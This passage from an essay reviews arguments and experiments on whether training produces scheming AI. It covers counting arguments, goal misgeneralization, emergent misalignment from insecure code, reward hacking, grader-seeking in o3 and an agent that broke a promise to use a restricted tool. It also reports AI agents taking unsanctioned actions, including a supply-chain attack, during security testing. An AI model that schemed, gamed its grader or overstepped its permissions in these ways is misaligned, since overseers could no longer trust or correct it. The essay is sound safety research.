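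The parallel shows that step 4 doesn't follow from step 3, because nearly all possible networks can have a property that trained networks lack. But it doesn't show that trained networks won't scheme. A network that has memorised its answers does badly on new test problems, whereas a schemer would do well on them because it was trying to. In his reply to the essay, Carlsmith made the related point that a schemer pursues the same goal during training and afterwards, so even if training favours networks that behave consistently, it isn't clear that this rules schemers out.

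### Indifference and the goal slot

Belrose and Pope trace the mistake to the principle of indifference, which says to give every possible outcome the same probability when you have no reason to favour any of them. This works for the faces of a die because people make dice to land on each face equally often. If you apply it to the angle at which a die comes to rest, you would expect dice to land balanced on a corner far more often than they do. If you divide the outcomes into "it happens" and "it doesn't", every event gets a probability of 50%. They reject the principle because its answer depends on how you divide up the possibilities.

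They also consider a way to rescue it. The philosopher Michael Huemer thinks we should apply indifference only to the most fundamental variables, the ones that explain the others. Suppose an AI had a "goal slot", a separate part holding its goal, and a general problem-solving engine that pursued whatever was in the slot. Goals would then explain behaviour, so we could be indifferent between goals without being indifferent between behaviours. The argument about scheming might then survive, though the one about overfitting would not.

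Belrose and Pope call the view that goals are fundamental in this sense "goal realism". They prefer "goal reductionism", which fits Belrose's earlier remark that goals are useful fictions. They doubt that training would produce a goal slot, because an engine that could serve any goal would have to keep much information it didn't need for its tasks.

They add that even an explicit internal target need not lead to scheming. They imagine a hospital system in which a language model proposes plans for operations and a second network picks the one it rates least likely to lead to a malpractice suit. As the system searches through more plans, they expect it to find ones that fool the second network, such as endlessly cleaning the operating room and never operating, but not plans to blackmail the hospital. That seems right for a network trained only to tell safe plans from risky ones in old records,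 but less so for one that has learned how hospitals work and makes its own plans.

Critics replied that biological organisms also evolved as wholes and still have quite separate parts. Carlsmith pointed out that he buys a flight to New York because he has the goal of going there. If AIs come to plan like this, I doubt it will matter much for safety whether we call their goals fundamental. But a goal slot would not make the counting argument work. Gradient descent would still determine which goal went into the slot, and having a slot would not make every possible goal equally likely.

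Belrose and Pope also argue that training doesn't have to give an AI exactly the right inner goal. The philosopher Jerry Fodor worried that natural selection couldn't make frogs aim at flies rather than at little black dots, since snapping at either gets the frog fed. Belrose and Pope answer that it is enough for a system to behave well in the situations it is likely to encounter. A commenter responded by citing birth rates, which have fallen to 0.78 children per woman in South Korea and about 1.0 in China. People there live in conditions that natural selection never tested, and it now matters whether they want children or just things that used to lead to children.

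### Turner's narrower claim

Belrose and Pope put the probability that scheming will emerge spontaneously at perhaps 0.1% or less. Turner, whose 2024 memo drew on a draft of their essay, makes a more limited claim. He dismisses the counting argument only for scaled-up pretraining with light reinforcement learning from human feedback, and he excludes systems that people deliberately train to be autonomous agents. He says he is not making a positive case that alignment is easy.

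That exclusion matters a lot. A commenter asked Turner about training AIs for a very long time, on tasks that reward results, until they learned to pursue outcomes in general. He agreed that this "could be a very bad idea" and added, "You train for agency, you might well get agency". The same commenter suspected that GPT-4 and Claude 3 had already received more than light reinforcement learning, and developers have since gone much further in training models to work as agents. Carlsmith's 25% estimate also applies to goal-directed models trained on long tasks, so he and Turner are largely discussing different systems.

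The commenter accepted Turner's main point but thought the probability of scheming was closer to 5% than 0.1%, even with light training. I find that more reasonable, because refuting one argument for scheming doesn't refute the others. Carlsmith gives two that are more than restatements of the counting argument. A model might pick up a long-term goal by accident and later realise that good behaviour would protect it. Or, once a model understands its training, turning it into a schemer might be the easiest way for gradient descent to improve the model's score.

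### Can the counting argument be repaired?

Evan Hubinger, an AI safety researcher who had made counting arguments of his own, agreed with Belrose and Pope that counting functions doesn't work, but proposed counting programs instead. In his version, a coin toss sets each bit on an endless tape, and the tape is read as a program. If a program that draws a straight line through some data takes 10 bits, one tape in 1,024 will begin with it. If a program that memorises the data takes 20 bits, only about one tape in a million will begin with that. Counted this way, simple rules that generalise are more common than memorisation, so the success of neural networks is no objection to counting arguments.

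Hubinger then applies this to scheming. Suppose it takes *a* bits to specify an aligned goal and *l* bits to specify that a goal is long-term, plus more bits to specify which long-term goal it is. A schemer can have any long-term goal, so schemers make up 2^−*l* of the tapes, while aligned systems make up 2^−*a*. If *l* is smaller than *a*, schemers are more common by a factor of 2^(*a*−*l*), even if each particular scheming goal is more complicated than the aligned one.

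This escapes the parallel with overfitting, but it needs *l* to be smaller than *a*, which Hubinger assumes. It also needs neural networks to favour short programs roughly as the coin-tossing does, and one of the essay's authors replied that deep learning doesn't resemble this in any meaningful way. Hubinger said he would be happy to count settings of a network's actual weights instead, but that nobody understands them well enough. Turner agrees that this is the relevant count and that nobody can do it yet. So the repaired argument describes one way training could favour schemers, but nobody has the numbers needed to tell whether it does.

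Carlsmith defended the hazy version with an analogy. Bob ate out on Saturday in a town with a thousand Chinese restaurants, a hundred Mexican ones and one Indian one. If that is all you know, you should think it quite likely that he had Chinese food. You then learn that he played golf last week, although the town has ten times as many cinemas as golf courses. Carlsmith doesn't think this should change your mind much about the restaurant. Likewise, he doesn't think learning that networks don't overfit should change our minds much about scheming.

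He is right that we have to start somewhere when we know very little, and Belrose and Pope don't offer a general alternative. But the number of restaurants is a better guide than the number of goals. A town has a thousand Chinese restaurants because a lot of people eat in them, so their number is evidence of what diners choose. We can't infer anything similar about gradient descent from the number of conceivable goals.

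Carlsmith also said that the count would matter much less if we had direct evidence about what training favours. Belrose and Pope offer some evidence of this kind. Networks tend to learn functions whose output changes only slightly when the input does, whereas a schemer has to change its behaviour dramatically when it notices subtle signs that it could escape. But they only sketch this argument, and it falls far short of justifying their 0.1% estimate.

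Another commenter suggested that networks generalise now because researchers worked hard to prevent overfitting, and that by analogy we should expect scheming until someone finds out how to prevent it. The commenter admitted to not knowing the history well, but the essay lends the idea some support. Belrose and Pope say that wider networks never generalise worse than narrow ones, but add in a footnote that this holds when developers adjust the starting weights and learning rate to suit the width. Scheming might also be harder to detect than overfitting, because a network that overfits fails on new examples, while a schemer would try not to fail.

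### The coin at the end of the level

CoinRun, a simple video game, shows how much depends on the training data. The player's character starts on the left of a level, avoids enemies and obstacles, and collects a coin. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021) trained an agent on levels where the coin was always at the right-hand end. They gave it a reward of 10 for reaching the coin and nothing for anything else. When they moved the coin, the agent generally ignored it and carried on competently to the end of the level. The agent had learned to go right, which had earned as much reward in training as going for the coin.

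Pope concluded from the ice cream example that developers should not reward an AI for bad actions. Following that advice would not have helped here, because the researchers only rewarded the agent for getting the coin.

The agent still collects a fair number of coins by accident. In a later version of the experiment, *CoinRun* (2023), an agent trained on 100,000 levels got the coin in 59.13% of the test levels. A program that switched at random between three rightward moves got it in 55.50%. The trained agent may have done slightly better only because it was better at avoiding monsters and lava.

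Langosco and colleagues then put the coin in a random place in just 2% of the training levels, and the agents became much better at going for the coin. More randomness helped further. In another replication, *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022), spreading the coins over the rightmost 20% of the level was enough to make the agent go for coins anywhere. An enormous number of strange rules would also have fitted those training levels, such as "go for the coin only if it is in the rightmost fifth", so counting the rules that fit would not have led you to expect the intended one.

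Varied data worked less quickly in a maze where the agent had to find cheese. The researchers placed the cheese at random within a region in the top right corner during training, and the agent kept relying on location until that region was quite large. In another maze, they trained an agent to reach a yellow line, then offered it a yellow gem and a red line. It went for the gem 89% of the time. The training data didn't determine whether colour or shape mattered, so its preference for colour came from the network's inductive bias.

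So developers can correct a mistaken goal with the right examples, at least in a simple game. But these researchers knew which two goals they needed to tell apart, and could easily make levels that separated them. It would be much harder to make realistic training examples that distinguish an AI that cares about people from one waiting for a chance to take over.

### Bertrand's paradox

A 2026 post returned to the counting argument using Bertrand's paradox. The problem is to find the probability that a random chord of a circle (a straight line between two points on the circle) is longer than a side of an equilateral triangle whose corners lie on the circle. The answer depends on how you choose the chord. It is 1/3 if you choose the two endpoints at random, 1/2 if you choose a random point along a radius and draw the chord through it at a right angle to the radius, and 1/4 if you choose the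 chord's midpoint at random from inside the circle.

Each method gives a different answer because it treats a different feature of the chord as equally likely to take any value. The post's author thinks arguments about AI goals have the same problem, since there is no single correct way to choose a mind "at random". Unlike Belrose and Pope, the author still gives counting arguments some weight, but gives them less weight the further they are from how developers train these systems.

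A commenter objected that the choice of method hardly matters if nearly all methods give the same answer. Bertrand's three answers are all moderate fractions, but the commenter argued that friendly goals would be rare under almost any reasonable way of measuring the space. For example, some of the possible weight settings of an enormous neural network would produce a superintelligence, but only a vanishingly small fraction of those superintelligences would be friendly.

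The author answered that very few of the possible DNA sequences for an organism at least as intelligent as a mouse would give it legs, yet it isn't hard for a selection process to produce them. I think the commenter is right about the rarity, but I agree with the author that it tells us little about what training will produce. For example, only a tiny fraction of possible weight settings produce fluent English, yet training routinely finds them.

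The commenter didn't really deny this. Using numbers made up for illustration, they first put the odds that a random superintelligent network would be friendly at 1 in 10^9999. They raised that to about 20% after accounting for pretraining, and to perhaps 50% after accounting for later training.

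## Do experiments show that trained models take their values from their data?

The optimists' argument requires that training data shape a model's values and that developers know which data will produce the values they want. A risk estimate as low as Pope and Belrose's depends on the second requirement, because data could just as easily shape a model in ways nobody intended. Experiments give strong evidence that data affect a model's values, but the evidence that developers can predict the effect is much more mixed.

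### Cheese or corner

The most direct test of shards used a small maze-solving network. In *Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network* (2023), Mini, Grietzer, Turner and colleagues studied one of Langosco and colleagues' cheese-finding networks. When the cheese was not in the top right corner, where it had been in training, the network sometimes went to the cheese and sometimes to the corner. If two shards, each active in certain contexts, produce these behaviors, it should be possible to predict from features of the maze where the network will go.

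The team looked at about 5,000 mazes in which the network had to choose between the cheese and the corner. Always guessing that it would choose the cheese would have been right in 71.4% of them, while a statistical model that used only three distances was right in 82.4%. One of these was the straight-line distance from the fork to the cheese, which helped predict the choice even after the team controlled for the number of steps. For an agent that simply weighed the cheese against the effort of reaching it, only the number of steps would matter, since it can't walk through walls. So the network's behaviour looks more like an attraction triggered by nearby cheese, as shard theory would suggest.

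The team also found part of the mechanism. In a layer halfway through the network, 11 of the 128 channels (grids of numbers computed from the image of the maze) tracked the location of the cheese. Changing just one of the layer's 32,768 numbers often sent the network to a place with no cheese. The edit didn't work for every location, and moving the real cheese worked better, so the team had probably not found all the relevant circuits.

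This network tended to head for the corner only because the cheese had been there in training, which is clear evidence that data matter. The study is weaker evidence that researchers can predict a network's behavior in advance, because the team chose the three distances after examining how the trained network behaved, and their predictions were still wrong in more than one maze in six.

### What models read about AI

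Pope's argument that values follow the data is mainly about language models. In *Alignment Pretraining*, Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) tested a version of it by training four models from scratch, each with 6.9 billion weights. The first learned from ordinary web text, and the second from the same text with most discussion of AI removed. The other two learned from ordinary text plus synthetic documents, about 1% of the total, in which AIs faced high-stakes decisions and behaved badly (for one model) or well (for the other).

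The researchers then gave each model thousands of short scenarios with two possible actions. In one scenario, an AI designing its successor can make the successor share the developers' goals or make it secretly loyal to the AI's own goals. The table shows how often each model chose the bad action before any further training.

| Pretraining text | Scenarios that the synthetic documents covered | Other scenarios |
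|---|---|---|
| Ordinary web text | 45% | 40% |
| Discussion of AI removed | 31% | 22% |
| Badly behaved AIs added | 51% | 40% |
| Well-behaved AIs added | 9% | 6% |

The 6% figure is the most impressive because the researchers wrote no documents for those scenarios. A small amount of relevant text greatly changed the model's choices in the intended direction, and the change carried over to new cases. This is what Pope's argument would lead you to expect. The result also fits Turner's worry that writing about dangerous AI might help make AI dangerous. Tice and colleagues credit his work as an influence on theirs.

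All four models then received the same training in following instructions and avoiding harm. When the researchers also told the models to be helpful, honest and harmless, the model that had read about well-behaved AIs chose the bad action 9% of the time, compared with 34% for the model trained on ordinary text. But the model that had read about badly behaved AIs also ended up better than the ordinary one, the opposite of what a developer would have expected from the table alone. Tice and colleagues suggest that early exposure to bad behaviour may make it easier for later training to remove.

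These were also multiple-choice questions, and the models were too small to carry out long tasks. A more capable model might pick the right action in a quiz and still do something else during a long task. In July 2026, some AI agents took unsanctioned action against real people and organisations while the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) was testing their hacking abilities, according to AISI's *Incident Report*. AISI later examined why one model, Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5, had pursued an unsanctioned supply-chain attack (an attack on a target through software it relies on). An optimist could reply that AISI had deliberately switched off some safety filters, but a model that cared about the people affected shouldn't have needed a filter to stop it.

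### Insecure code

Jan Betley and colleagues (2025) found that training a language model on a narrow set of bad examples can have broad effects on its behaviour. According to *Re-Emergent Misalignment* (2025), they fine-tuned models, or trained them further, on examples of an assistant writing code with security holes. The models then wrote insecure code, but they also gave toxic and harmful answers to ordinary questions unrelated to programming. This effect, known as emergent misalignment, was strongest in OpenAI's GPT-4o and the coding model Qwen2.5-Coder-32B-Instruct.

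Training on secure code didn't have this effect, and neither did training on insecure code that the researchers presented as educational, so the security holes alone can't explain the change. The models seem to have learned something about the kind of assistant that would slip insecure code to a user who hadn't asked for it.

In human writing, people who sabotage others' work tend to be unpleasant in other ways too, and the models may have picked up that association. If so, training on a few kinds of good behaviour might also improve a model more generally, which gives optimists some encouragement. But the models' broader misbehaviour would have been hard to predict from the data, because a developer who read every training example would have found flawed programs and nothing about how to treat people. Tice and colleagues also found that their documents about well-behaved AIs did not protect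 a model against emergent misalignment.

### Honest answers, more cheating

Such problems can still occur when developers check that every training example ends in the right behaviour. In *Training a Reward Hacker Despite Perfect Labels* (2025), Ariana Azarbal and colleagues found a case of this involving reward hacking, which means exploiting a flaw in how a task is scored.

Researchers gave GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, programming problems that each came with one incorrect test. One problem asked for a function that returns the smallest of three numbers, but a test wrongly gave 20 as the smallest of 10, 20 and 0. The only way to pass that test is to add a special case for those numbers. The researchers told the model to pass the tests even if that meant adding special cases, and it cheated 28% of the time. They threw away every solution in which it had cheated and kept 146 honest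 ones, many of which they checked by hand.

The researchers then trained the model on the honest solutions, but left out the instruction that had encouraged cheating. On new problems of the same kind, the model cheated more than it had before training. When they left the instruction in, training on the honest solutions made the model cheat less.

The likely explanation is the reasoning the model wrote before each answer. Half of these passages mentioned the tests, and 32% stated an intention to pass them. In the example above, the model considered writing a special case before deciding to "initially implement the correct logic first". Training on such passages taught the model to think about the tests even when nobody had told it to, and sometimes it then cheated.

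The same data made GPT-4o cheat more but made GPT-4.1 and GPT-4.1-mini cheat less, since those two had cheated a lot to begin with. But every model cheated more than it did when the researchers left the instruction in. The researchers don't think this explains why leading models cheat today.

Turner mentored the project and had suggested that perfect labels might still produce bad behaviour. He called the result "a win" for his view that reward strengthens the computations that led to it. He credited himself and Pope with thinking about training this way, but said his prediction had been less precise than the result. One commenter objected that people had worried about models earning reward for the wrong reasons long before 2022. Another replied that in those earlier scenarios the bad motive helps the model earn reward, whereas here thinking about the tests did not help it answer honestly,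 and it learned the habit anyway.

A harder objection to answer is that the researchers trained the model to produce the reasoning as well as the answers, so it isn't very surprising that it learned to produce more of that reasoning. Turner's original claim also covers hidden computations, and training could make an answer more likely by strengthening a different computation from the one that first produced it. A commenter on *Training a Reward Hacker Despite Perfect Labels* proposed training on the answers without the reasoning, and the post's author agreed that this would be valuable.

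The experiment still supports the optimists' view that data influences models, and Turner's view that training affects how a model reaches an answer as well as which answer it gives. But it makes control look harder, because the researchers had selected only honest answers.

*Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training* (2026) describes a general way in which reinforcement learning can spread habits that nobody rewarded. The researchers use the Price equation, which biologists use to describe evolution. In its simplest form,

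Δz̄ = Cov(w, z) / w̄

Here z̄ is how common a trait is, w is how strongly selection favours each individual (in this case, each answer), and w̄ is the average of w. Suppose half of a model's answers are polite, and 60% of the polite answers are correct but only 40% of the curt ones are. If training makes answers more common in proportion to how often they are correct, the covariance is 0.05 and w̄ is 0.5, so politeness rises by 0.1, from 50% to 60%, even though training rewarded only correctness.

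The researchers saw the same pattern in a toy system. A trait that had no effect on reward became more common when it was correlated with good actions and less common when it was correlated with bad ones. It could not spread if no action displayed it. This is encouraging insofar as developers can measure the correlations and predict which traits will spread. But they have to think of a trait before they can measure it, and few people would have thought to check whether honest programmers had mentioned the tests.

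### Does reward become the target?

Turner expected trained agents to develop only a weak interest in reward. In *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) measured how this interest changed during the training of o3, an OpenAI reasoning model. They used copies saved at different stages of a reinforcement learning run that aimed to improve the model's abilities and included no safety training.

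A model that does what its developers want is difficult to distinguish from one that does what its grader (the automated process that scores its work) rewards, because the two behave identically whenever the grader rewards what the developers want. Højmark and colleagues therefore trained two copies of the same model, each on thousands of invented documents, such as news articles and internal memos, in which the grader rewarded something other than what the developers wanted. One copy's documents described a grader that rewarded finishing tasks at any cost while OpenAI's leadership wanted honesty, and the other's described the reverse.

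Both copies then had to promise a supervisor not to use a restricted tool, although they couldn't complete their task without it. Late in training, the copy that had read that the grader rewarded finishing the task broke its promise 87% of the time, compared with 9% for the copy that had read that the grader rewarded honesty. The gap was smaller earlier in training, when the figures were 40% and 24%.

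The researchers found a similar trend for morally unimportant choices, such as whether to use single or double quotation marks in code. Later versions of o3 were more likely to follow the grader when it conflicted with users, OpenAI's leadership or a fictional EU law. When two of those other authorities conflicted, the model's preferences changed much less across versions, so o3 had probably not just become more obedient to everyone. *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (2026), a shorter account of the same work, describes a late version that was asked for a random odd number but answered 4 after noticing a stray description of a grader that rewarded even numbers.

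These results count against Turner's expectation that interest in reward would stay weak, at least for this training run. They also fit Marks's objection about timing. But they don't refute Turner's account of how reward works. Højmark and colleagues cite him for the point that a model can earn a lot of reward without representing reward. If working out what the grader will score highly often leads to reward, then on Turner's account training should strengthen that habit. The best optimistic reading is that models don't seek reward automatically, so developers might be able to prevent it by changing which habits they reinforce.

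There is also some evidence that reinforcement learning doesn't always have this effect. vigji (2026), in *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?*, tried to repeat the experiment on Olmo 3, an open model with published versions from before and after reinforcement learning, and did not find the effect. One failure to replicate on a different model doesn't show that the o3 result was wrong, but it means we can't assume the result holds for reinforcement learning in general.

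Where reward-seeking does appear, it may be unusually hard to remove. In CoinRun, adding a few levels with the coin elsewhere was enough to correct the agent. Developers can't correct a reward-seeking model in the same way, because a model that correctly works out what the grader rewards will score well on any task they add.

More varied training might even make the problem worse. In Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), Teun van der Weij and colleagues introduce a mathematical framework for measuring which training pressures make a trait more common. It predicts that, for a fixed amount of training, greater variety will favour strategies that work in many environments, such as seeking reward. For example, a trick that works on only one task has 100 chances to be reinforced if 1,000 rounds of training are spread evenly over 10 tasks, but only one chance if they are spread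 over 1,000 tasks. The habit of working out what the grader wants could be reinforced in every round in both cases.

*Physics of RL* reaches a similar hypothesis using a toy model. In that model, even a system that starts out very unlikely to reason about reward can end up doing so if its training is varied enough, though the less inclined it is at the start, the more variety this takes. So while varied training helped in CoinRun by ruling out a mistaken goal, it could also favour seeking reward, the one mistaken goal it can't rule out.

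### Choosing good traits

Toy models also suggest a reason why pretraining might matter so much. Geodesic's *toy models of initialisation effects on rl dynamics*, from the group that ran the alignment pretraining study, examines how a model's initial tendencies affect later reinforcement learning, including "rich-get-richer dynamics". A model that often acts from good motives at the start gives training more opportunities to reinforce them. If that is right, filling the pretraining data with examples of well-behaved AIs could help even if later training has a larger effect on what the model does.

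Developers can also reward good traits directly. Jagadeesh and colleagues at OpenAI (2026) rewarded traits such as truthfulness in realistic scenarios and found improvements on several broader tests of alignment. Samyani and Jozdien (2026), in *Beneficial Trait RL*, repeated the experiment with their own data on the open model GPT-OSS-20B. After only 100 training steps, the model did better in areas the training hadn't covered and was harder to push into playing a bad character. This is the best evidence here that developers can give a model a trait they have chosen.

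Samyani and Jozdien got much weaker results on the other models they tried. They suspect that their data weren't good enough for those models, and that newer models had less room to improve. Less room to improve would be good news, but if the data were the problem, a method that works on one model may need a lot of adjustment for the next.

Better behaviour also doesn't show what motivates a model. Puria (2026), in *Puria's Shortform*, distinguishes training that changes a model's actions from training that changes its motivations, and urges humility about how well anyone can predict changes in motivation. A model that had learned to please its grader would also become more truthful if the grader rewarded truthfulness. Researchers could check for this with Højmark and colleagues' method, by training two copies of the improved model on opposite accounts of what the grader rewards and testing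 whether both still tell the truth.
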